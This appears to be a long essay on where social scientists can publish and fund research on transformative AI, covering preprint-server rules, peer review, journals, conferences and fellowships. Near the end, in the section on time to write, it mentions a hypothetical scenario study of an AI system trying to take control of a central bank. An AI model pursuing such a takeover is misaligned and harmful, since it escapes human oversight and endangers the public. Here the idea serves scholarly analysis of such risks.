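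Friendship and money make frank criticism harder. In the San Francisco Bay Area, safety researchers often work with, live with or date people at the companies they study or the foundations that fund them. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled these conflicts in good faith. Even so, a young researcher may hesitate before publicly telling a potential funder that a favourite scenario makes no sense. Academics have these conflicts too, but journals try to keep an author's close collaborators from refereeing the paper.

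Transformer also argues that the community has given up the public's trust in science. It cites a Pew survey in which a large majority of American adults were confident that scientists act in the public interest. The survey is weak support for peer review in particular, since many respondents may not know what it is. A better argument for peer review is that an official who has to defend a decision will find a refereed article easier to cite than a forum post.

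### Whether referees do better than commenters

Growiec complained about his referees in a LessWrong post, but he also wrote there that peer review, for all its flaws, is the best tool for keeping scientific debate rigorous. He argued that if journals keep rejecting work on transformative AI, the debate will be settled in blog posts, videos and arXiv papers, where controversy will count for more than logic.

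One commenter asked Growiec whether any evidence could change his mind or whether his view was an affirmation of faith, and which other systems he had considered. Growiec said he knew of two: working papers with no outside review, and edited volumes whose reviewers are publicly known and often picked by the authors. He thought both were worse at ensuring quality. He did not mention open comment on a public post, which he was using at the time, or The Unjournal, which pays experts to review working papers in public.

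The evidence on peer review is mixed. In 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the papers, and each rejected roughly half of what the other accepted. With random decisions, that share would have been about three quarters. So the committees did detect something about quality, but luck decided many of the acceptances. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on forum comments.

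Several commenters under Growiec's post speculated about why editors had turned the paper down, and some suspected political or financial motives. None of them examined the model, partly because he had written about publishing. The thread still illustrates a weakness of open comment. Readers respond to whatever interests them, so a post without objections may be correct, or nobody may have checked it. An editor asks referees to assess the whole paper, and the author has to answer them to get it published. Referees can do this badly, though, and by Growiec's account one of his wrote four short sentences.

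Another commenter had published about ten peer-reviewed papers on transformative AI, after many rejections. This is evidence that journals aren't closed to the subject, but an author who has time for that many rejections probably isn't facing a tenure deadline.

Everyone can read forum comments, which gives them one clear advantage over referee reports. Growiec's referees objected to the assumption that an AI takeover could never be reversed, but their reports stayed private. If they had raised the objection on a forum, later readers could have seen both the criticism and the reply. Referee reports have the advantage of anonymity. A junior scholar can tell a famous one in a confidential report that the main assumption is wrong, but may not dare to say so in a comment under a post.

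Growiec is probably right about finished papers, especially those with proofs or data, where someone has to check the details. He is less clearly right about early scenarios, because an author can get useful comments on a rough idea long before it is ready for a journal. An author can also combine the two methods by posting a draft, revising it and then submitting it.

Some AI safety researchers evidently want peer review too, and have set up the Alignment Journal with philanthropic money. The journal has begun inviting papers and plans to open submissions to everyone in October 2026. Its editors welcome work that connects alignment with game theory, mechanism design or social choice theory, so they might consider a contract theorist's proof about how to control a dangerous agent. For now, they are unlikely to review papers on the societal impacts, ethics or governance of AI, such as a study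 of how AI would affect democracy.

### What the community asked of social scientists

In OpenAI's *AI safety needs social scientists* (2019), Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell asked for help with a much narrower problem than the title suggests. They wanted to train AI systems on people's answers to questions about their values, but those answers can be unreliable. For example, people judge an action differently depending on whether the question includes the word "morally".

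One proposed remedy was debate, in which two AI systems argue about a question in front of a human judge, whose decisions then help to train them. Nobody knew how well this would work with real judges, and the language models of 2019 were too weak to argue about complicated moral questions. Irving and Askell therefore suggested that two people debate while a third judges. Researchers would later apply what they learned to AI systems.

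They needed people who could design careful experiments on human judgement and didn't require knowledge of machine learning. They listed economics and political science among the relevant fields, alongside psychology and cognitive science. But an economist who took the job would have run experiments on human judges, which has little to do with growth or wages.

A few years later, many readers had taken the title as a general invitation. Vael Gates, who has a doctorate in computational cognitive science and had spent years looking for a role in AI safety, tried to correct them in *Social scientists interested in AI safety*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gates guessed that there were zero to two such jobs a year, and that they suited only top quantitative researchers who could program. One applicant for a similar job at DeepMind reported that the early interviews covered neural networks,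 coding and algorithms, but not experiments on people.

Gates advised most social scientists who cared about AI risk to do something else. They could retrain for technical research or move into policy, operations or building up the AI safety community. Gates warned that those who moved into policy wouldn't get to "use" their background. In a footnote, Gates partly exempted theoretical economics, including game theory and principal-agent problems, because it might be useful without further training in AI.

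Several commenters disagreed. One said AI governance had many open questions for economists, political scientists and sociologists, and gave an example from a current project: how the supply of research talent affects technological progress at the top firms. Another, who had worked on AI safety projects for the UK government, had found the sociologists on those teams "massively useful". A third thought the field could absorb 5,000 or more social scientists over thirty years. Gates conceded that too few people from governance had seen the draft.

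The best objection came from a reviewer, TJ, who said that the post "conflates job security with true demand". The world might need a hundred social scientists on a problem even if nobody will pay for them. Gates accepted this and described the post as advice about jobs available at the time. The post is therefore poor evidence about what research is worth doing, and it is out of date as a guide to today's jobs. But it shows how a political scientist could read widely in this community and conclude that the community had no use for political science.

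### arXiv's new rules

Posting a paper on a preprint server is nearly as quick as posting on a forum, and colleagues can cite the paper without embarrassment. But the servers have become harder to use since the autumn of 2025, and their new rules are especially difficult for researchers who write scenario studies.

On 31 October 2025, arXiv stopped taking review articles and position papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had already accepted them through peer review. Review articles summarise earlier research, and position papers argue for a view without new data or a theorem. Authors have to supply proof of acceptance, and The Decoder reports that arXiv will probably reject the paper without it.

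arXiv blamed a flood of papers written with AI. Many of the review articles were "little more than annotated bibliographies", according to the announcement quoted by 404 Media. That complaint has little to do with position papers, but the rule covers both. It doesn't apply to ordinary research papers about technology and society, so an author's first problem is to persuade a moderator that a scenario study is research. A study with a formal model should pass as theory. One that makes its argument in prose looks much more like a position paper.

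The second change restricts who may submit. arXiv requires endorsement, in which an established author vouches for someone new to a subject area. Until 21 January 2026, most people at universities got it automatically through their email address. A new author must now also have co-written an earlier arXiv paper in the area, or find a personal endorser. Mathematics adopted this arrangement first, and *Math Endorsement* sets out the two conditions for automatic endorsement there, a claimed paper and an institutional address.

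arXiv doesn't require endorsers to check that a paper is correct, but it asks them to refuse anyone who doesn't know the basic facts of the field, or whose work is entirely disconnected from current research in it. Endorsers may also ask strangers to prove who they are. Monperrus, a researcher who says generative AI has increased the number of endorsement requests he gets, has a three-step procedure that begins with a verified LinkedIn profile.

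In May 2026 Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors whose papers contain clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist. According to 404 Media, he said that after the ban these authors would need a peer-reviewed venue to accept each paper before they could post it on arXiv. arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, later described a milder policy, telling CERN Courier (2026) that arXiv requires prior acceptance in "a number of cases" and typically lifts the requirement after three accepted papers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) approved of the ban but doubted that anyone could enforce it at scale.

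### SocArXiv's pause and its policy

SocArXiv, a preprint server for the social sciences, went further in November 2025 and stopped taking new papers on AI topics for 90 days, including "theories about the future of AI". It made exceptions for papers that a peer-reviewed journal had already accepted. It also considered empirical studies of AI in society case by case, giving the effect of AI on workers in an organisation as an example. Under these rules, SocArXiv might well have accepted a draft of the call-centre study but would almost certainly have rejected a draft of *The Economics of p(doom)*.

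The organisers said they wanted to make such papers faster and easier to reject. Cohen, the sociologist who directs SocArXiv, says the pause also gave them time to write a proper policy and encouraged authors to submit elsewhere.

SocArXiv's *AI Policy* (March 2026) no longer bans papers about AI. It allows authors to use AI for translation, copy-editing and data analysis if they disclose it, but not to use AI-generated text word for word. SocArXiv also refuses some kinds of work regardless of who wrote them, including superficial "proposed framework" papers that make big claims. It may make an exception if the paper has passed peer review or the author appeals.

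The moderators also look for signs that a machine wrote the paper, including unsubstantiated grand theories, "fanciful equations", implausible assumptions without evidence, and untestable claims. A hurried moderator could find most of these even in a good scenario study. Another warning sign is a paper in many short sections with bullet points, which is how people often write on LessWrong. An author who uploads a forum post unchanged therefore risks having it flagged as machine-written.

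Other servers have adopted similar restrictions. The *AI policy* of engrXiv, an engineering server, repeats much of SocArXiv's wording and also excludes papers strictly about AI that have little to do with engineering. PhilSci-Archive, a philosophy of science server, now requires endorsement for most new contributors who have never held a university position.

### Why the servers did this

Papers now arrive at all these servers faster than people can read them. According to *Spinout FAQ*, which explains arXiv's move out of Cornell University in July 2026, arXiv receives about 24,000 submissions in an average month and has recently often received more than 30,000. It has nearly 30 staff, and volunteers do most of the judging. Moderators could once reject many bad papers at a glance. Singh (2025), writing for the research institute Data & Society, describes how language models have made that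 harder by producing text that looks like scholarship.

Requiring acceptance by a journal is a blunt rule, but it is tempting for a server that receives mostly bad papers. Suppose a server receives 100 papers a month with theories about the future of AI, and only five are serious. Moderators who go by warning signs catch 90% of the bad papers but also reject 30% of the serious ones. About ten bad papers and three or four serious ones get through, so most of what readers see is still bad. If the server requires journal acceptance instead, nearly all the bad papers disappear and the moderators have very little to read. But the researchers who wrote the five serious papers can't share a draft there until a journal has accepted it.

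The rules are a reasonable response to the servers' problem, and there is no sign that anyone designed them to suppress research on transformative AI. They still harm serious authors in the field, because their papers arrive alongside many grand theories about AI from chatbot users. A labour economist submitting a new estimate of the minimum wage's effects does not face this problem.

### SSRN

SSRN, a preprint server owned by the publisher Elsevier, is popular with economists and legal scholars and doesn't require endorsement. Its staff screen papers but don't referee them. *What are SSRN's submission guidelines?*, last updated in August 2026, lists "frameworks" among the content that SSRN typically refuses, along with book chapters and articles that have no references. SSRN doesn't explain individual rejections or consider appeals, so if its staff mistake a scenario study for a framework,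 the author can't find out why it was rejected.

SSRN also asks authors to disclose any material use of generative AI. *What is SSRN's Policy on the Use of Generative AI by Authors?* exempts basic grammar and spelling checks but requires disclosure if a tool substantively changed the structure of an author's sentences.

In computer science, SSRN and arXiv now have nearly opposite rules. *Can I submit a previously published paper to SSRN?* explains that SSRN stopped accepting finished, peer-reviewed papers in that field to concentrate on unpublished work. SSRN may therefore accept an unpublished position paper on AI that arXiv's computer science section would reject. Once a journal has published the paper, arXiv may accept it but SSRN will not.

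### A political scientist's options

Consider a political scientist at a European university who has never posted on arXiv. In her paper, she argues that AI could turn governments into something like oil states. The paper has references and a list of early signs to watch for, but no new data or formal model. No journal has accepted it yet. She wrote it herself, then used a chatbot to improve its English.

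| Route | What she needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv, computer science | A personal endorser, and proof of peer-reviewed acceptance if it is a position paper | She has no acceptance to show |
| arXiv, economics | A personal endorser in economics | Moderators decline it or move it to computer science |
| SocArXiv | An ORCID (a free researcher identifier) and a statement of how she used AI | Moderators take it for an unsupported grand theory |
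| SSRN | A full author profile, and a statement on AI if the chatbot changed her sentences substantively | Staff class it as a framework, and she can't appeal |
| LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum | An account, and a moderator's approval of her first post | Her own discipline never sees it |

arXiv is her worst choice. It has no section for political science, so she would have to present the paper as economics or as a study of computers and society. A co-author with arXiv papers in the right area could submit it for her. Once she had claimed that paper as her own, her university address should qualify her to submit later ones in the same area. But a co-author wouldn't get her around the rule on position papers.

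She could also turn the argument into a small formal model, with a government that chooses how much to spend on its citizens and an economy that needs fewer of them each year. That would make the paper look like theory and strengthen her case for posting it in arXiv's economics section. On SocArXiv the equations would help only if they contributed to the argument, because the moderators watch for equations that are just decoration.

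SocArXiv is probably the best place to start, since it serves her discipline and she can appeal if the moderators misjudge the paper. Her introduction should say what evidence would count against her argument and how it differs from existing work on oil states. If SocArXiv rejects the paper, she can try SSRN. Her university may also have a repository. The Stanford Digital Repository, for example, offers Stanford authors a permanent identifier for position papers that arXiv no longer takes without peer review, although fewer people are likely to find a paper there.

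She can post a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, with a link to the full paper, whether or not the preprint servers accept it. She might get comments from people who know more than she does about what AI can do. She would do better to email the draft to a few political scientists for comments on whether governments listen to the people they tax.

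## Journals, volumes and conferences that have accepted this work

Charles Jones and Daron Acemoglu have published papers in established economics journals on the large-scale effects of AI. They started from very different views of the technology, and their papers took different routes to publication.

### Jones on growth and extinction

In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones, a growth theorist at Stanford, asks how long society should use an AI that speeds up economic growth but might kill everyone. The 16-page paper appeared in *American Economic Review: Insights*, the American Economic Association's journal for short papers.

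His first model contains a single decision, the number of years $T$ for which society uses the AI. Over that time consumption per person grows from $c_0$ to $c_0e^{gT}$, and humanity survives with probability $e^{-\delta T}$, where $\delta$ is the yearly risk of extinction. Society should stop when

$$\frac{u(c)}{u'(c)\,c} = \frac{g}{\delta}$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans' willingness to pay for safety implies that a year of life is worth about $250,000, and the average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so the left side is now about 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra consumption. The right side is the growth that society gets per unit of risk.

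With growth of 10% a year and a 1% yearly risk, the right side is 10. If utility is logarithmic, consumption has to rise 55-fold before the left side reaches 10. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction in that time is $1-e^{-0.4}$, or about one in three. If the benefit from consumption has an upper limit, as it does in many standard models, society should stop using the AI much sooner. In Jones's main example of this kind, it stops after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction over that period. If the yearly risk is 2%, the right side is 5, so society shouldn't use the AI at all.

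In the working-paper version, Jones (2023) calls the two risk values "completely made up". Growiec and Prettner's referees objected to numbers of this kind, but Jones used his more carefully. He says at the start that he isn't trying to give an exact answer, and he adds a second model that doesn't need a value for the yearly risk. Growiec and Prettner drew a conclusion about the world's actual spending on AI safety.

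Jones also stayed close to his earlier work, which covered the trade-off between growth and dangerous technologies and how to value lives in growth models. He needed only about a page to introduce the premise, mostly by citing AI researchers' warnings.

Many people had heard the argument before the journal published it. Markus' Academy (2025), a Princeton lecture series, hosted Jones in May 2023, about 19 months before publication. He marked a draft from that September "Version 0.7". Jones acknowledges audiences at Oxford, Stanford and the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, and specialists in transformative AI such as Tom Davidson and Phil Trammell. An assistant professor with the same idea would have struggled to get half as many invitations.

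### Acemoglu on productivity

Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, estimates how much AI will raise American productivity over ten years. He uses a version of Hulten's theorem, which says that the gain for the whole economy is the share of tasks affected multiplied by the average cost saving. His main calculation is

$$0.20 \times 0.23 \times 0.144 \approx 0.0066$$

The first number is the share of work tasks that AI could affect, weighted by wages. The second is the share of those tasks that AI could do profitably, which he takes from a study of computer vision. The third is the average saving in total costs. The result is a productivity gain of no more than 0.66% over the decade. He lowers this to 0.53% to allow for tasks that will be hard for AI to learn because success depends heavily on context.

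The cost-saving estimate comes partly from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's call-centre study. A forecast that runs into the 2030s therefore depends partly on results from a 2020 AI assistant, which is a clear example of the problem of temporal validity.

This is not a scenario study of transformative AI. Acemoglu leaves out the possibility that AI will transform science because he thinks large advances of this sort are unlikely within ten years. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for fairly small changes, so someone who expects AI to do most research couldn't just put bigger numbers into it. But the paper shows that economists can publish a forecast with assumptions that the author calls speculative. It helps that nearly every number comes from someone else's study, which referees can check.

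Acemoglu also presented his paper by invitation, on 4 April 2024, at a panel meeting of *Economic Policy*, the European journal that published it (MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative, *Economic Policy Invited Policy Session*, 2024). The article was online six months later. Two editors handled it, and two economists, David Hémous and Benoît Cœuré, wrote discussions that a library catalogue lists alongside it (Hémous, *David Hémous discussion of*, 2025). Hémous was then a visiting scholar at the MIT initiative, which Acemoglu co-directs, and the two had written papers together. An ordinary journal would usually avoid choosing such a close colleague as a referee. This doesn't mean that Hémous went easy on the paper, and readers can check his comments.

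### Author standing, form and topic

Jones's paper shows that good economics journals will publish work about extinction, so a blanket refusal can't explain the lack of published work. It is much harder to say why either paper was accepted. Both authors were famous, used standard tools and kept their models simple. Acemoglu shared the Nobel Prize in economics the month his article became available online.

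Growiec and Prettner wrote on the same subject as Jones, also using formal theory, and had far more trouble getting published, which suggests that an author's standing matters. But they also made stronger claims, and we don't know how many rejections, if any, Jones or Acemoglu had received for earlier versions. The American Economic Association's trial of hiding authors' names from referees may eventually show how much names matter in general. It will tell us less about a paper like Jones's, which any referee in the field would have recognised.

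A paper's form and its author's reputation may help at different points in an editor's reading. An editor can quickly see that a short model with one decision is economics, whoever wrote it. A well-known name makes the editor more willing to read past a strange premise. If so, a junior author has more reason than Jones did to use a familiar model and make modest claims.

### The Stanford workshop and its book

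The economists Ajay Agrawal, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek have created a route to publication that avoids ordinary submission. The *ETAI White Paper* (2024) includes thanks to participants in a workshop on the economics of transformative AI, held at Asilomar, California, in March 2024. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which Brynjolfsson directs, paid for the workshop.

The research agenda that Brynjolfsson and two colleagues published in 2025 covers some of the same ground. Its nine challenges are growth, innovation, income distribution, relations between national economies, the spread of information, AI safety, decision-making power, human well-being, and how society will get through the transition. Several of these belong at least as much to political science and sociology as to economics. The final version appeared in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing society's magazine.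 It will reach many AI researchers there, but a junior economist would get little credit for an article in that magazine.

A second workshop, held by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), took place at Stanford on 18 and 19 September 2025. According to NBER, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Microsoft supported it. Authors had 20 minutes to present, discussants had ten, and the audience had 20. NBER's conferences are by invitation, according to its *Economics of Transformative AI Workshop* (2025), but it is unclear whether the organisers also considered unsolicited papers.

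*The Economics of Transformative AI* (Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek 2026) collects sixteen papers from the workshop, each followed by a comment from one or more other economists. A bookseller listed the publication date as 21 September 2026, about a year after the workshop. That is less than half the average wait for acceptance at a leading economics journal.

The chapters consider AI well beyond today's capabilities. Pascual Restrepo writes about work and growth once machines can do everything people do. Betsey Stevenson asks what people would have to fear in such a world. Jones examines how much society should spend to reduce AI's existential risk, which is very close to the policy question that caused Growiec and Prettner trouble.

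A journal coeditor can reject a scenario study because the topic seems too narrow or strange. The editors of this volume had chosen the topic, so invited authors didn't have to persuade them that transformative AI deserved a paper. Discussants could still criticize a chapter's argument, but they couldn't reject the chapter at the outset.

Editors of an invited volume choose contributors before they have seen a finished paper, so they naturally choose people they know. The table of contents of *The Economics of Transformative AI* suggests quite a small circle. Each of the three editors co-wrote a chapter, and Agrawal also co-wrote a comment on someone else's chapter. Avi Goldfarb is both an author and a commenter, and Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan each have two chapters. Less established researchers also appear, often with a famous co-author. Joseph Stiglitz, for example, wrote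 his chapter with Màxim Ventura-Bolet, a colleague at Columbia. For a doctoral student, the most realistic way into a book like this may be to co-write a chapter with a supervisor who has been invited.

### The Digitalist Papers

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also publishes the Digitalist Papers, an essay series for a wider audience. The second volume, on transformative AI, came out in December 2025 with 21 essays, according to Project Liberty Institute's *Stanford Digital Economy Lab Releases “The Digitalist Papers, Volume 2”* (2025). Brynjolfsson says there that "we asked contributors" to explore how society can prepare, so this was an invited volume too.

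Essays leave more room for scenarios than economics articles do. David Autor and Neil Thompson describe several futures for work, from gradual automation to the complete displacement of labour. Four researchers at the policy institute RAND use game theory to study an AI race between the United States and China. The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposes that governments let people around the world invest in AI companies within an agreed framework.

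The contributors also include OpenAI's finance chief, Anthropic's chief of staff and a former head of Google. Academics who contribute appear alongside influential people, but that won't reassure colleagues who think of transformative AI as a marketing term. There is again a lot of overlap, as five chapters in the NBER book each share at least one author with an essay here on much the same subject. Counting every publication would therefore make the field look bigger than it is.

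### NBER's open calls

Economists without an invitation can submit papers to NBER's other conferences on AI. In its *Economics of Artificial Intelligence* call for papers for a 2024 meeting on political economy, NBER especially welcomed submissions from early-career scholars and people with no NBER affiliation. It asked for original research but also accepted overviews that offer a research agenda. Papers were due on 1 June, and authors were to hear back by the end of the month. NBER also accepted submissions from outsiders for its 2026 meeting on China and promised decisions in about a month.

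These conferences cover AI in general, so a paper on a post-work economy would compete with studies of how firms use chatbots today. A conference talk also counts for little by itself. NBER's recent call for papers for *AI and Economic Measurement* addressed this problem by letting authors have the *Journal of Financial Economics*, a leading finance journal, consider the same paper, unless the journal had already rejected it. A similar agreement with a general economics journal would help junior researchers on transformative AI a lot, since they would get both an audience and a chance at a publication that committees recognise.

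### Position papers at machine learning conferences

Machine learning conferences are the most open to this work. ICML, one of the largest, started a track for position papers in 2024, and NeurIPS followed a year later. ICML tells reviewers to judge whether the argument is compelling and deserves more attention, whether or not they agree with it. Economics journals don't give this instruction to referees who doubt that transformative AI is coming.

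ICML has accepted position papers on social science topics. Those chosen for talks in 2025 include one arguing that AI safety should put the future of work first and another on what AI regulators can learn from social media regulation (dblp, *42nd ICML 2025*, 2025). ICML (2025) reports 73 position papers that year, compared with 3,260 papers in the main track.

The NeurIPS position paper track was much more selective in its first year. Engelhardt and Gorman (2025), in *Updates from the NeurIPS 2025 Position Paper Track*, counted 657 submissions. After withdrawals and desk rejections, 496 remained, and NeurIPS (2025) accepted 40 of them, about 8%. The track also ran late. About 35% of reviewers failed to respond, according to NeurIPS (2026), and some authors missed deadlines at other conferences while they waited.

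For 2026, the chairs of the NeurIPS position track promised to bring its acceptance standards and timing closer to those of the other tracks, which should improve the odds of acceptance. For comparison, ICML's main track accepted 27% of submissions in 2026, according to figures in ICML (2026). But the NeurIPS position track also grew to 969 submissions, many of which seemed to be written by chatbots. NeurIPS (2026) desk-rejected 178 for breaking its rule that people must write the papers, and asked for evidence that another 123 had complied. In a small test, its detection software did not flag text that an AI had only proofread or translated, which will matter to authors whose first language isn't English.

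Anyone can submit to NeurIPS, and its call welcomes methods from other disciplines "without restriction". Reviewers don't see the author's name, so an unknown sociologist has roughly the same chance as a famous economist like Daron Acemoglu. The paper can be nine pages long. In 2026, submissions were due on 6 May and decisions on 24 September, less than five months later. Acceptance also satisfies arXiv's rule that position papers must be peer reviewed before they can be posted there.

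However, a scenario study fits the format less well than it might seem to. Under the call, a paper should argue for what should be done and state that position in its title. "If AI does most cognitive work, governments will depend less on their citizens" would not be enough. The author would have to argue, say, that governments should spread the ownership of AI companies before that happens. That recommendation makes sense only if the scenario is reasonably likely, so the author would again have to defend a forecast. The paper also has to interest people who build AI systems, who may not care how it changes a debate about oil states.

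### Ethics conferences

Two smaller conferences, the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT) and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society, seem a more natural fit for social scientists. Both publish work by lawyers, philosophers and social scientists as well as computer scientists. The NeurIPS chairs consider FAccT papers similar in style and content to many NeurIPS position papers.

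FAccT's community mostly studies harm from systems that already exist, such as discrimination in hiring software, and many of its members share Gebru's suspicion of talk about general intelligence. A paper on how AI firms treat data workers would fit well there, but a paper on what happens after nobody needs to work might face hostile reviewers. The ethics and society conference is probably the better choice for a long-run argument. FAccT has also let authors publish only an abstract in its proceedings, so they can submit the full paper to a journal in their own discipline. This option is especially useful to someone whose department ignores conference papers.

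### Political science and sociology

For political scientists, *The Oxford Handbook of AI Governance* is a reasonable substitute for the NBER volume. Its editors include Justin Bullock, Korinek, and the political scientists Valerie Hudson and Baobao Zhang. Most of the book covers AI governance in general, but one chapter, by Korinek and Megan Juelfs, discusses a future in which human labour may no longer be needed.

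Political scientists have also made the subject look like normal scholarship by studying earlier transformations. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), published by Princeton University Press, Jeffrey Ding compares how leading countries fared in past industrial revolutions. He argues that the countries that came out ahead were those that spread a general-purpose technology widely through their economies, and then applies the argument to AI and US-China rivalry. The evidence is historical, so a reviewer can assess it without any view on when transformative AI will arrive. But this approach works only as far as AI resembles steam or electricity. If AI can replace human workers altogether, the past cases may be of little help in predicting what follows.

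A university-press book of this kind can help a political scientist win tenure, but an equally good one would probably help an economist less.

Sociology seems to have no equivalent of the Stanford workshop or the book that came from it, although special issues are easy to miss. Kelly Joyce and colleagues published *Toward a Sociology of Artificial Intelligence* in *Socius* in 2021. Like the economists' agenda, it is a call for research, but on inequality and structural change around AI rather than on a world in which AI does most of the work. A 2025 special issue of *Sociological Methods & Research* on generative AI covered how sociologists could use the technology in their own research.

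Economists have used special issues to publish this work outside the best-known journals. In 2025, for example, the Polish economics journal *Gospodarka Narodowa* published a special issue on the economic effects of generative AI. Growiec's introduction to that issue appears in the citation list for *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. A sociologist could propose a similar issue without asking the discipline to change its standards, because journals already let guest editors choose a theme.

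Economics may be ahead partly because of luck. A handful of senior economists took up transformative AI early, and they already had research centres, donors and access to NBER conferences. Almost any economist will also accept a formal model as the basis of a paper, while sociologists have no shared format for writing about a society that doesn't exist yet.

### The Unjournal

The Unjournal tries to separate evaluation from publication by paying experts to assess working papers and posting their reports and ratings. It doesn't accept or reject papers. Authors can propose their own work, and The Unjournal also looks for research that might affect important decisions.

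Its founder, David Reinstein, makes the case in *Reshaping academic evaluation*. He says that in about 20 years as an academic economist, roughly half the conversations he heard over coffee were about who got into journals and how unfair it was. He complains that editors throw away useful work when they reject a paper, because nobody else ever reads the referee's comments, which may run to ten pages. With public ratings, readers could set their own standard. A government department, for example, might ignore any paper without two reviews and an average accuracy score above 3.

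This could suit scenario studies particularly well. A journal editor has to combine judgements of the reasoning and the premise into one decision, but an evaluator can call the reasoning excellent and the premise far-fetched, and let readers decide how much the premise matters to them.

Reinstein may underestimate how much of the usual delay comes from authors. His rough sketch of the process at top journals allows four to twelve weeks for a revision, but most authors in Hadavand and colleagues' study took much longer on their first revision. An author who no longer needs an acceptance might skip some of the revision work, and it is unclear whether that would make the paper worse.

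The bigger problem is that committees don't yet know how to weigh a rating. A favorable evaluation might help if a tenure letter writer quotes it, but it won't replace a journal article. A harsh one stays online, unlike a journal rejection, which is private. Tenured authors can take that risk more easily than the people who most need an alternative to journals.

### What promotion committees would count

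The judgements about committees below are estimates from what each discipline usually rewards, because departments rarely publish rules about such venues.

| Venue | Who can get in | Time | Economics committee | Political science or sociology committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AER: Insights* | Anyone with a short paper | About four months to acceptance in 2020 and 2021 | Yes, a great deal | Yes, though as work outside the discipline |
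| NBER volume | Mostly invited authors | About a year from workshop to book | A little | A little, less than an article |
| Digitalist Papers | Invited authors | Varies | As public engagement | As public engagement |
| NBER open calls | Anyone with a finished paper | About a month to a decision | Only the article that follows | Only the article that follows |
| NeurIPS position track | Anyone | Under five months | Rarely | Rarely |
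| University-press book | Anyone with a proposal | Often years | Less than articles | Yes, often a great deal |
| The Unjournal | Authors of public working papers | Varies | Not yet | Not yet |

Departments of business, public policy and information studies may be more generous about the conference papers, since they hire from several disciplines.

### Would a new journal help?

Some people, including a commenter on Growiec's post, would like a journal devoted to transformative AI. Its editors would already accept the topic as worth studying and could recruit referees who know both economics and AI. The Alignment Journal won't meet this need for now, as it is unlikely to review work on how AI affects society.

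A new journal would have little value to a junior author at first. Scopus, a database universities use to track publications, normally requires about two years of issues before it will consider a journal. If a journal launched in the month an assistant professor started work, the professor might be halfway through the tenure clock before an article in it appeared in the university's records, even if Scopus accepted the journal promptly. The journal would still have no reputation, and a committee might suspect that its referees all share the same beliefs about AI.

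Famous economists could give the journal some reputation by publishing in it, but they already have other places to publish. A cheaper experiment would be a temporary journal on one question, such as who would own the income if AI did most work. NBER already lists a "pop-up journal" on the economic return to research and development among its projects. An established journal could also give guest editors a special issue and keep its own referees. That would produce fewer papers than a new journal, but junior authors could list them under a journal name their committee already recognises.

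## Fellowships, grants and jobs outside the university

Journals that are more open to research on transformative AI only help authors who have finished a paper. To finish one, a social scientist needs money, time away from teaching, colleagues who know something about AI, and sometimes data that only a company holds. Since 2025, foundations, research institutes and AI companies have begun to offer these, but few of them fund scenario studies, and several programmes have run only once.

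### Time to write

The payments company Stripe asked most directly for work on transformative AI. Its Economics of AI Fellowship, led by the economist Basil Halperin, offered at least $10,000 each to 15 to 20 graduate students and early-career researchers in 2025. Applicants didn't need a project or any background in AI. Students with a specific idea could ask for more money to replace their pay as a teaching or research assistant. The fellowship also included a conference in San Francisco and a chance to use data from Stripe and its customers.

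Stripe wanted research that was forward-looking, quick, of lasting importance and worthy of publication in top journals. Those aims are hard to combine, given what top journals prefer. A short formal model like Jones's was probably a fellow's best chance of meeting them all. Applications for what Stripe called its initial cohort closed on 15 April 2025, and Stripe doesn't appear to have announced another.

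The Center for AI Safety's *AI and Society Fellowship* ran from 1 June to 21 August 2026 at the nonprofit's San Francisco offices. It paid $25,000 plus travel and was open to full professors as well as doctoral students in economics, law, international relations and nearby fields. Fellows chose their own questions. The center wanted "novel, forward-looking research" on how advanced AI may reshape society. It preferred some output within three to six months and accepted blog posts and lecture series as well as papers.

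The dates fall in the American summer break, so most American professors could go without asking for leave. But fellows normally had to attend in person and pay for their own housing in an expensive city, which is difficult for anyone with young children. The fellowship also lasts only three months, while a single paper might take a year to write.

The Institute for Humane Studies (IHS), an American organisation that supports classical liberal scholars, offers much less money but is unusually open to sceptics. In its call for proposals, *Debating AI Existential Risk*, IHS complains that people haven't looked hard enough at how AI would bring about a catastrophe, and invites social scientists and humanities scholars to examine whether the social, political and economic steps are realistic. A scholar could, for instance, write a scenario study of an AI system trying to take control of a central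 bank and work out where existing rules would stop it. Most grants are no more than $5,000, which might cover a research trip but not a term off teaching. IHS gave priority to proposals that arrived by 2 March 2026 and set no final deadline.

### Training and a first post

A political scientist who has never studied AI may need some teaching before a grant is of much use. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Call for Applications* (2026) offered such teaching to an inaugural group of 15 to 20 social scientists at different career stages. Fellows attend monthly online sessions, develop research proposals in small groups, and meet in Oxford from 8 to 10 October 2026 at the initiative's expense. They can then compete for seed grants and course buyouts, though some may receive neither.

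Unlike the San Francisco fellowship, the Oxford programme fits around a normal teaching job. It also builds on what political scientists already know, with topics that include monitoring regimes, the politics of regulation, and AI's relationship to authoritarian rule and democratic backsliding. Someone who has spent ten years on arms inspections can write about inspecting AI developers without moving far from their earlier work, which should keep the pivot penalty small.

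The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) ran a three-month fellowship on the same summer dates as the Center for AI Safety's. It paid $15,000, or $22,000 for senior fellows, who could work remotely or in Washington. Each fellow worked with an AI policy expert. IAPS advertised the fellowship to professionals who wanted to move into AI policy, so an academic who took it was more likely to be leaving the university than gathering material for a journal article.

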